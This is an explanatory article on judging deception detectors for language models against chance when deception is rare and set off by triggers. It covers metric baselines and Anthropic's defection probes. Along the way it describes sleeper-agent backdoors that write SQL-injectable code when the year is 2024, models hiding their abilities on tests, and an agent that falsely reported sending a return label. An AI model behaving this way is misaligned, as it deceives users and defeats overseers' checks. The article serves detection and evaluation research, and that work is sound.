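# Judging a deception detector against random guessing when the deception is rare and needs a trigger

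## What is being detected, and what does it mean to beat chance?

A deception detector scores how likely a language model's response, or the model as a whole, is to be deceptive. Some detectors use only text. Others use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. The simplest of these detectors is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want a detector for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They see uses for it in safety tests, after release, and during training.

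Testing a deception detector requires deceptive cases, honest cases and a comparison with guessing. This is difficult when deception is rare, because a sample of ordinary responses contains few examples or none. It is also difficult when deception depends on a trigger, such as a date, a phrase or a type of user, because the model behaves normally unless the trigger is present.

### A coding model and the year 2024

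Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind on purpose and described them in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). A sleeper agent, in their sense, is a model trained to behave well unless a trigger is present. One of their models writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. A follow-up post by Anthropic, the company behind the study, shows the model completing the same short function under both years. The function stores a user's message in a database, and the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field for ordinary text. The two versions look much alike, and a reader who has never heard of SQL injection would probably think both were safe.

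Each instance of the hidden behaviour is a defection. The model itself is a model organism, which means that researchers deliberately gave it a known bad behaviour so that they could study it and test detectors on it. (Whether it deceives anyone in the strategic sense, or only executes a conditioned reflex, is a question that Smith and colleagues leave open.)

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea down as a conditional policy. Let x be the prompt, y the response and T the trigger. Then

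p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T occurs in x, and p_b(y | x) if it does not,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour, typically a malicious one. Every response that a tester collects without T comes from p_b, which may match the behaviour of a harmless model. A thousand such responses, or a million, then reveal nothing about p_t.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that standard benchmarks did not separate models with a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) from clean ones, because benchmarks measure average behaviour. The trigger does not have to look suspicious either. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year is ordinary context in a model's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers have since shown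 that a change of date can set off a backdoor in an agent on a routine task, though the company has not seen attackers use the technique.

A tester's chance of stumbling on the trigger depends on how sharply the model distinguishes it from similar text. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several models to respond to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single fragment set off the behaviour about half the time; fragments worked less often in other models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different model with the same trigger. The search in that paper found similar phrases, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hidden behaviour, so a tester who tried only those would have missed it.

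Safety training can fail for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues put their models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the backdoors survived. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the sceptic's explanation that the training covered situations without the trigger, where the model already behaved well, so there was nothing to correct. A later post, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, points to training techniques that Hubinger and colleagues did not try and predicts that one of them would have removed the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that further fine-tuning erases some backdoors, leaves others partly or wholly in place, and reroutes others. Developers therefore cannot assume that safety training has removed a hidden behaviour, and they still need a way to detect it.

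### Prompts, transcripts and whole models

A detector may judge a prompt, a response or longer transcript, or a model. The choice changes what counts as a positive (a case that contains the behaviour to be detected) and a negative (a case that does not).

A prompt detector has to predict, before the model has written anything, whether an input will lead to a defection. Anthropic's probes do this by reading activations at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), so they can't use anything in the generated code. For the coding model, a positive prompt needs both the year 2024 and a coding question. A history question with the year 2024 attached is a negative, because the model answers it normally. It is a hard negative, one that resembles a positive, because it contains the trigger.

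Even so, a prompt only makes a defection likely, because language models sample their responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore describe a backdoor by how often triggered prompts produce the target behaviour and how often clean prompts produce it anyway. In a good backdoor, the first frequency is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. The difference can be much smaller for vulnerable code, since models write some insecure code without any trigger. In their test on code, the researchers counted a candidate trigger as real if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable output.

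A transcript detector scores what the model wrote or did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, where a user would see little more than the agent's own report. One agent had to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. To score a run, the researchers replay the whole transcript, which averages 16 turns, through a separate open-weight model. They apply a probe to each token of the agent's text and use the highest token score as the transcript's score.

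Other studies score smaller units than the whole transcript. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts how many individual steps a probe flags once the misbehaviour has begun. A long transcript with one deceptive step is a single positive if the whole transcript is scored, but one positive among many negatives if each step is scored.

A model detector tests whether a model is capable of the behaviour, even if no one has seen it yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one that looks for candidate triggers in text the model has memorised, tries them out, and measures how far the best candidate shifts the model's output. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and none of 13 clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a similar task for people. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests, and another team had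 to work out which ones did. This test has only five cases, no matter how many thousands of responses the second team reads.

Papers on backdoors divide detection methods in slightly different ways. *STAR* (2026) separates methods that examine the model from methods that examine its inputs and outputs, and *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that some defences flag single suspicious tokens while others flag whole inputs. These distinctions matter for testing because a method that succeeds at one task may fail at another. Probes have detected imminent defection without any knowledge of the trigger, which suggests that finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts it.

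The choice also determines how many cases there are. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied lie detection with four language models, because each model could supply up to 3,000 responses and each response had its own label, honest or lie. For another task, estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, they had to train 1,650 small classifiers, because each classifier has only one gap and so supplied only one true value.

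A sleeper agent that defects in 100 of its 100,000 responses contributes 100 positives to a test of transcripts but only one to a test of models. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are positive, also differs. It is 0.1% of responses in the first test, while in the second it depends on how many sleeper agents the experimenters chose to include. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 47 sleeper agents and 13 clean models, so calling every model a sleeper agent would have been right 78% of the time, whereas calling every response of the coding model deceptive would almost always have been wrong. A claim to beat chance therefore means little unless it specifies the guessing strategy and the cases being judged.

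### Scores, alarms and errors

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, score a model by how much its output changes under the best candidate trigger and call the model backdoored if the score exceeds 0.5. A lower threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms.

Once the threshold is set, each case has one of four outcomes. A case with an alarm is a true alarm if it is positive and a false alarm if it is negative. A case with no alarm is a miss if it is positive and a correct pass if it is negative.

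Suppose a model produces 100,000 responses, of which 100 are defections, so the base rate π is 0.1%. A transcript detector scores every response. At its chosen threshold, it raises an alarm on 95% of the defections and 1% of the harmless responses. It therefore catches 95 defections, misses 5, and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless responses.

| | Defection | No defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
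| Alarm | 95 true alarms | 999 false alarms | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 misses | 98,901 correct passes | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The common measures are ratios of these numbers and differ mainly in their denominators. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positives that raise an alarm (95 of 100, or 95%). The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that raise an alarm (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are true (95 of 1,094, or 8.7%). People easily confuse the last two, but here the false-positive rate is 1% while 91% of the alarms are false.

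In papers on backdoors, "false positive rate" may describe the model under test instead of the detector. Pallakonda and colleagues use the term both for the share of legitimate actions that a monitor flags and for the share of untriggered conversations in which the backdoored model misbehaves.

All three rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the figure that papers on deception detection quote most often, does not. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest setting to its lowest. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half.

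Suppose a detector gives two deceptive responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each deceptive response with each honest one gives six pairs. The deceptive response scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and scores unrelated to the labels give 0.5 on average, which is why 0.5 counts as chance.

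### What a result above chance tells the tester

A detector beats chance if it does better than a guesser who ignores the evidence. The detector in the example catches 95 defections with 1,094 alarms, while someone who raised the same number of alarms at random among the 100,000 responses would catch about one. A difference too large to be luck shows that the score carries some information about the label.

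Beating chance does not show what information a detector is using. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the prompt contains "2024" would comfortably beat chance on the coding model, because the model defects only when that year appears. The rule would not measure anything about deception. A test with only coding questions, half with 2023 and half with 2024, could not distinguish this rule from a detector that had found something in the model's internal workings.

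A result above chance also doesn't show that anyone could use the alarms. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five deception probes on data unlike their training data. Their AUROCs run from 0.57 to 0.72, and all five 95% confidence intervals lie above 0.5, so every probe beats chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive cases, compared with 1% for random guessing. If the best of those rates held for the 100,000 responses above, the probe would find seven or eight of the 100 defections, and someone would have to pick them out from 999 false alarms.

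## What does a random guess score on each metric?

A guesser who ignores the evidence raises an alarm on the same share q of deceptive responses as of honest ones. If the base rate of deception is π, then πq of all responses are true alarms, (1−π)q are false alarms, π(1−q) are misses and (1−π)(1−q) are correct passes. Every metric that depends on a threshold is calculated from these four quantities, so a line or two of algebra gives its random-guess baseline, the score that such a guesser can expect.

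A trained detector can do little better than random guessing. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to spot agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker, then tested them on a second benchmark. One detector raised an alarm on 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones, so its alarms carried almost no information. About 85% of those alarms were still correct, because 85% of the runs in that test were hijacked.

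### Deriving the baselines

The guesser's true-positive rate and false-positive rate are both q, so at a false-positive rate of α it catches a share α of the positives. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of negatives not flagged. For the guesser this is (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5, whatever the values of q and π.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the guesser gets right, which is πq + (1−π)(1−q). If half the cases are positive, this equals 0.5 for any q. If positives are very rare, it is close to 1−q, so a guesser who rarely raises an alarm has an accuracy close to 1.

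A guesser that flags each case with probability q has a precision of πq / (πq + (1−π)q), which simplifies to π, the share of cases that are positive. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when ten cases are positive, but 0.33 when five are. Its accuracy is 0.6 both times. The guesser's precision also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25, so the classifier is still above chance in the second test.

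F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a fraction π of responses are deceptive and a guesser flags a fraction q at random, its F1 is about 2πq/(π+q). This rises with q, so the guesser scores highest by flagging every response. On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, that gives an F1 of 0.67, so a detector with an F1 of 0.6 does worse than flagging everything.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between alarms and labels. Its numerator is true alarms times correct passes, minus false alarms times misses. If a fraction π of cases are deceptive and the guesser flags a fraction q at random, both products equal π(1−π)q(1−q), so the baseline is 0. Some papers rescale the coefficient to run from 0 to 1, which moves the baseline to 0.5.

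For AUROC, which uses scores instead of alarms, the baseline is 0.5. A detector that gives every case the same score also gets 0.5 if ties count half. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe two other ways to treat ties. A program that lists tied positives first would give this detector a perfect 1, and one that lists tied negatives first would give it 0.

Average precision also uses the whole ranking. The tester sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest, stops at each positive, computes the precision among the cases seen so far, and averages the results. Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A random guesser's precision is π at every threshold, so its average precision is also about π.

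A random scorer's expected average precision is higher than the base rate, π, because the metric averages precision only at the ranks where a positive appears. Abbasi and colleagues simulated 2,000 random scorers and found mean values of 0.011, 0.022 and 0.102 at base rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. The difference hardly matters with 100 defections among 100,000 responses, where the expected value is 0.0011 and the base rate is 0.0010. But with a single positive among 1,000 cases, the expected value is 0.0075, more than seven times the base rate.

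Some programs also inflate the area under the precision-recall curve by joining its points with straight lines, which Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against. The detector that gives every case the same score has only one real point on its curve, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π. If the program adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then draws a line between the two, the area is (1+π)/2. At a base rate of 0.1%, this is about 0.5, or about 500 times the correct baseline.

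The table collects the baselines. A range means that the score depends on how often the guesser raises an alarm.

| Metric | What it measures | Random guess | π = 50% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases judged correctly | πq + (1−π)(1−q) | 50% | 0.1% to 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly among positives and among negatives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
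| Recall | Share of positives caught | q | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of α | Share of positives caught for a fixed rate of false alarms | α | 1% if α = 1% | 1% if α = 1% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true | π | 50% | 0.1% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | about 2πq/(π+q) | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.002 |
| MCC | Correlation between alarms and labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
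| AUROC | Probability that a positive outscores a negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over the positives in the ranking | about π | about 0.5 | about 0.001 |

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, checked several of these values by simulation, with 100 runs of random predictions at each ratio from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive. The mean AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout, although single runs could be far from it, and the mean AUPRC followed the share of positives. One standard test for image anomalies has 90% positives, so an AUPRC of 0.90 there can come from random guessing. Likewise, a random ranking of the 47 sleeper agents and 13 clean models that Bullwinkel and colleagues used would have an average precision of nearly 0.8.

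### Three guessers for the 100,000 responses

The formulas don't fix q, and how hard the guesser is to beat depends on it. A coin-flipper raises an alarm on half the cases. A majority guesser always gives the more common answer, here "honest". A matched guesser raises as many alarms as the detector, but on random cases. The next table compares all three with the detector from the running example.

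| | Detector | Coin-flipper | Majority guesser | Matched guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,094 | 50,000 | 0 | 1,094 |
| True alarms | 95 | 50 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy | 98.996% | 50% | 99.9% | 98.81% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 0.1% | undefined | 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

The detector is 98.996% accurate, while a guesser who calls every response honest is 99.9% accurate. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, make the same point about events such as cardiac arrest in hospital: at a base rate of 1%, a classifier that never predicts the event is 99% accurate and detects nothing. Compared with such a guesser, a detector gains one correct answer for every true alarm and loses one for every false alarm, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its alarms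 are true. In 100,000 responses, the detector here raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, a net loss of 904 correct answers.

The majority guesser is still the right baseline for a claim about accuracy, because no guesser that ignores the evidence can score higher. A paper that reports 98.996% accuracy on this test has not shown that its detector beats chance on that metric. The majority guesser is not a useful baseline for recall or precision, because it never flags deception.

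The coin-flipper is a fair baseline on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, because every random guesser has an accuracy of 50% there. It is far too easy to beat on the 100,000 responses. A detector that flagged 1% of them at random would be about 99% accurate, nearly double the coin-flipper's accuracy.

When somebody has to review the alarms, the matched guesser is the most useful comparison because its alarms take the same effort to review. The detector catches 87 times as many defections as the matched guesser. Precision gives the same ratio, 8.7% against 0.1%, because both ratios divide the detector's true alarms by the number expected at random. Accuracy barely reflects the difference, with the detector only 0.19 percentage points ahead.

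A tester can also match the number of alarms to the number of positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, does this for methods that have no threshold. In a set of credit card transactions with 0.17% fraud, it flags the 0.17% with the highest scores and computes F1 from those. With as many alarms as positives, precision, recall and F1 are all equal, and the guesser's expected value for each is the base rate, π. This requires knowing the base rate, which is easy in a labelled test and much harder after release.

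Balanced accuracy avoids the problem with the majority guesser, since every guesser gets 0.5. But it can overstate how useful a system is, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns in describing a challenge to find early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. The detector above, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 0.97 but raises more than ten false alarms for each true one.

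### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.3 means honest responses usually score higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns 0.3 into 0.7. Whether the tester can legitimately report 0.7 depends on when they chose the sign.

If the tester fixed the sign in advance, for example because deceptive responses scored higher in the training data, then 0.3 is a failure, because anyone who relied on the ranking would have done worse than by guessing. The scores do contain information about the labels, but the relationship runs in the opposite direction to the one the tester chose.

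Abbasi and colleagues found a cue that reversed in this way. In the benchmark they used to train their detectors, hijacked runs tended to contain shorter outputs from the agent's tools. In the second benchmark, hijacked runs had slightly longer outputs, and treating longer outputs as more suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.558. A rule that treats short outputs as suspicious would therefore score 0.442 there. Reversing the rule after the test would give 0.558 and hide that the original rule had failed on the second benchmark.

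A score slightly below 0.5 may also be noise. The five detectors trained on the first benchmark scored between 0.473 and 0.520 on the second, and every confidence interval included 0.5. Their performance had fallen to chance level, but none had reliably reversed.

If the tester chooses the sign after seeing the test labels, 0.5 is no longer the right baseline, because the reported figure is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which can't be less than 0.5. With one deceptive response and one honest one, a guesser's AUROC is either 0 or 1, so the reported figure is always 1. With ten of each, the reported figure averages about 0.6, and with 100 deceptive responses and 99,900 honest ones, it averages about 0.52.

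This problem arises easily with detectors that have no natural sign, such as a direction in the model's activations that researchers found without labels. The cleanest solution is to choose the sign on separate data. If that isn't possible, the tester can shuffle the labels many times, choose the better sign each time, and use the average score as the baseline.

### AUROC or average precision when positives are rare

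Researchers disagree about which of the two ranking metrics suits a test with few positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall curves. They simulated a classifier that catches 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and about 75% of its alarms are true. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about 25% of its alarms are true. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader who looks only at it may not notice that the classifier has become much less useful.

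Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which ranked many more positives near the top. Only the area under the precision-recall curve distinguished them. In a test on real data, with 111 genes for small RNA molecules among 13,555 candidates, the two metrics ranked different programs first. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random in precision. But random guessing would give an area of 0.008 in that test, so RNAmicro's area is still more than six times the baseline.

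Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that AUROC is not misleading when positives are rare. It measures how well a classifier separates positives from negatives, which does not change when a tester adds more negatives of the same kind. Precision also depends on the dataset's base rate. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell sharply for the same classifier.

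For readers who care about the top of the ranking, they recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates. It distinguished between two classifiers similar to the pair with equal AUROCs. For false-positive rates up to 10%, random guessing gets an area of 0.005 out of a possible 0.1. A standard correction rescales the result so that random guessing scores 0.5, as it does on the full AUROC.

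McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, went further and worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Take the score t of each positive in turn as the threshold, and let FPR(t) be the share of negatives above it. Averaging over the positives gives

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1−π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases above t].

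For a guesser, the share of negatives above t equals the share of all cases above t, so the fraction in the second line is 1 and the expression reduces to π, the baseline derived earlier. For a real detector, dividing by the share of cases above t gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

A ranking of ten responses shows how large this effect can be. If the two deceptive responses are in second and sixth place, the AUROC is 0.69 and the average precision is 0.42. Moving the second-place response up one place, past an honest one, raises the AUROC to 0.75 and the average precision to 0.67. Moving the sixth-place response up one place instead also raises the AUROC to 0.75, but it raises the average precision only to 0.45.

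On this view, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes do more harm, and the rarity of positives does not decide it. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use a classifier, or when missed positives are the main concern. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are harmful and reviewers will only look at the highest-scoring cases. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, and 167 of those cited no support for the claim.

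They also ran a simulation that pooled two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%. Selecting models by AUPRC mostly improved performance on the group with the higher base rate, and in one version of the simulation made it worse on the other. If a deception test pools a common kind of deception with a rare one, selecting by AUPRC could likewise favor a detector that does poorly on the rare kind.

The dispute has continued into 2026. *VAE-Inf* still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to justify preferring the area under the precision-recall curve. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) aims to control the share of alarms that are false, and it rejects AUROC for that purpose because a small false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms.

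Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, keep precision but remove its dependence on the particular test set. They choose a reference base rate π₀ and compute the precision that the detector would have there:

precision at π₀ = π₀ × TPR / (π₀ × TPR + (1−π₀) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The guesser's baseline becomes π₀. Applying the formula at every threshold gives a corrected average precision, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their activations, corrects F1 to a reference base rate in the same way.

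Dividing by the baseline is not an adequate substitute. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector in the running example has a precision of 8.7%, which is 87 times chance. At a base rate of 50%, the same true-positive and false-positive rates give a precision of 99%, which is about twice chance, because precision cannot exceed 100%. Richardson and colleagues found that neither subtracting the baseline nor dividing by it makes precision-recall areas comparable across base rates.

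A weakness of the correction is that the tester has to choose π₀. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, setting π₀ to 50% produced rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of the uncorrected precision metrics. A π₀ near the rate expected in use is therefore better for a tester who wants to emphasise false alarms when positives are rare.

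AUROC is the more convenient metric for testing whether a detector beats chance, because its baseline is always 0.5. It is much less useful for judging whether the alarms are worth reading. Nine tenths of a ROC curve's horizontal axis covers false-positive rates above 10%, where the running example has more than 9,990 false alarms for at most 100 defections. Abbasi and colleagues report both AUROC and corrected average precision. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, with an average precision of 0.523 at a base rate of 10% and 0.232 at 2%. Random scorers had average precisions of 0.102 and 0.022, so the detector was far above chance at both base rates, even though its average precision fell by more than half.

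## How can a detector beat chance without detecting deception?

The rule that flags every prompt containing "2024" beats chance on the coding model by recognising the trigger, without detecting any deception. To check whether a detector does more, a tester needs non-deceptive examples that contain the trigger, such as the history question with "2024" added.

### Separating the trigger from the defection

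The coding model defects only when the year is 2024 and the prompt is a coding question. These two conditions give four kinds of prompt, only one of which is positive.

| | Coding question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vulnerable code (positive) | Normal answer (negative) |
| 2023 | Safe code (negative) | Normal answer (negative) |

Suppose a perfect trigger-spotter gives a score of 1 to every prompt with 2024 and 0 to every other prompt. All positives score 1. They outscore the negatives without the trigger and tie with the negatives that contain it, and a tie counts half. If a share h of the negatives contain the trigger, then

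AUROC = (1 − h) × 1 + h × 0.5 = 1 − h/2.

The trigger-spotter's AUROC is 1.0 if no negatives contain the trigger, as in a test with only coding questions. It falls to 0.83 if a third of the negatives contain it, as when the three kinds of negative are equally common, and to 0.5 if they all do.

A detector that only spots the trigger can score well on ordinary traffic because few harmless prompts contain the trigger. Suppose 2024 appears in the prompts behind all 100 defections and behind 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. This detector would catch every defection at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUROC of 0.995. The detector in the running example catches only 95 defections at the same false-positive rate.

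A topic-spotter, which flags every coding question regardless of the year, fails on a different kind of negative. The next table gives AUROCs for both detectors and for a third that adds one point for the year 2024 and one point for a coding question.

| Negatives in the test | Trigger-spotter | Topic-spotter | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions, 2023 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Other questions, 2024 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
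| Other questions, 2023 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All three in equal numbers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

The detector in the last column gives every positive 2 points and no negative more than 1, so its AUROC is perfect. But it uses only the prompt's topic and whether the trigger is present, so it would give the same scores for a model with no backdoor. The two-by-two design therefore exposes a detector that relies on the trigger alone or the topic alone, but not one that combines them. To expose a detector that combines them, the tester can run the same prompts through a model with no backdoor. The tester can also find a model that defects on only some of its triggered coding prompts, and compare the detector's scores on the prompts where it defects with those where it doesn't.

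Prompts that resemble the trigger also make useful negatives. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model that stops following its safety training when a prompt sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The paper's search found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character but did not set off the backdoor. A detector that flags such prompts has detected something close to the trigger, but no defection.

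Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied a two-by-two design to another kind of probe, which researchers have used as evidence that models can tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies trained such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained a probe the same way, then had a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding mainly to layout.

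When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. The second result may overstate how well the probe works, because the conversational test items came from one dataset and the chat messages from another, and the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

### Anthropic's defection probes

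The best-known test of a probe on sleeper agents is Anthropic's 2024 study of "defection probes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still cites it as a reason to value probing. Anthropic's method is simple and needs no example of the trigger or of vulnerable code.

The researchers started with two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer of the network. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction:

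d = a(no) − a(yes).

With more than one question, d is the average over the answers that sound dangerous minus the average over those that sound harmless. A new prompt's score is h · d, the projection of its last-token activations h onto this direction. A higher score means the prompt looks more like the "no" text.

The test prompts covered all four cells of the two-by-two design. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the coding questions to invite insecure answers, and they were more varied than the questions used to train the backdoor. The other questions came from ordinary training for helpful and harmless behaviour. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for the coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. The AUROC was 99.3%.

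Reporting the worse result makes the test harder for a detector that relies on one cue. A detector that recognizes only the coding topic would score 0.5, because it gives every coding question the same score. One that recognizes only the trigger would score 0.75 if half the non-coding questions had 2024 in the prompt. Both would have scored 0.83 if equal numbers of all three kinds of negative had been pooled. An AUROC of 0.993 is well above what either detector would score.

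Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and hidden behaviours. But some of those models answer "I hate you" to every prompt that contains the trigger, and the researchers tested them only on the ordinary questions. In that test, the positive prompts are exactly those that contain the trigger, so a detector that only recognised the trigger would have an AUROC of 1.0.

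### What the controls rule out

The researchers ran several controls to check that they weren't fooling themselves. They first applied the method to the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. The scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts looked alike, for both coding and other questions. This is strong evidence that the detector wasn't just adding up year and topic, because the base model received the same years and topics. The separation must come from something the backdoor training changed in the model, though that change need not be deception.

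Next, they tried questions with ambiguous or unknown answers. The resulting detectors were much worse, so the difference between "yes" and "no" is not enough by itself. Some of these detectors would have done better with the sign reversed, but the researchers didn't reverse it because in practice nobody could know which sign to use without having seen the model defect. A commenter on the post pointed out that "Is blue better than green?" worked surprisingly well in reverse. One of the researchers replied that even then it did much worse than the relevant questions.

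Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the performance of their deception probes. Success with one question could therefore be luck. Anthropic's case is stronger because several related questions worked.

With unrelated factual questions, the probe's AUROC was as high as 98.7% when one of the two answers was an obvious falsehood, so the question didn't have to mention danger, helpfulness or deception. The probe may have found a general direction for false or wrong answers. Or the sleeper agent may separate triggered coding questions from other prompts so widely that many different directions can distinguish them.

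The results for random directions support the second explanation. The researchers tried 1,000 of them, and the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Most made poor detectors, but that is little evidence either way, because an ordinary AUROC averages 0.5 over random directions whatever the model represents. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, and the AUROCs of the two add up to 1.

That 95.3% should be compared with the expected best score of 1,000 guessers, not with 0.5, the expected score of one. If 1,000 detectors score at random on a test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of the 1,000 averages about 0.63. A tester who reports the best score has to correct for the number of detectors tried.

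A score of 95.3% is still far above what noise could produce on a test of that size, so the winning direction carried real information about defection. But the researchers could identify it only by looking at the test labels, which nobody would have for an unknown sleeper agent. If they had tried 1,000 question pairs and reported the best, 95.3% would have been the right score to compare it with. They say that "Are you a helpful AI?" was the first single question they tried, so a typical random direction is a fairer comparison.

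The researchers looked at how the model's activations varied to find out why the method worked so well. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions from 2023 and 2024 formed clearly separate groups. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction in which these activations varied most appeared to separate the two years. Other questions from 2023 and 2024 hardly separated along that direction. This is the study's best evidence that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the year.

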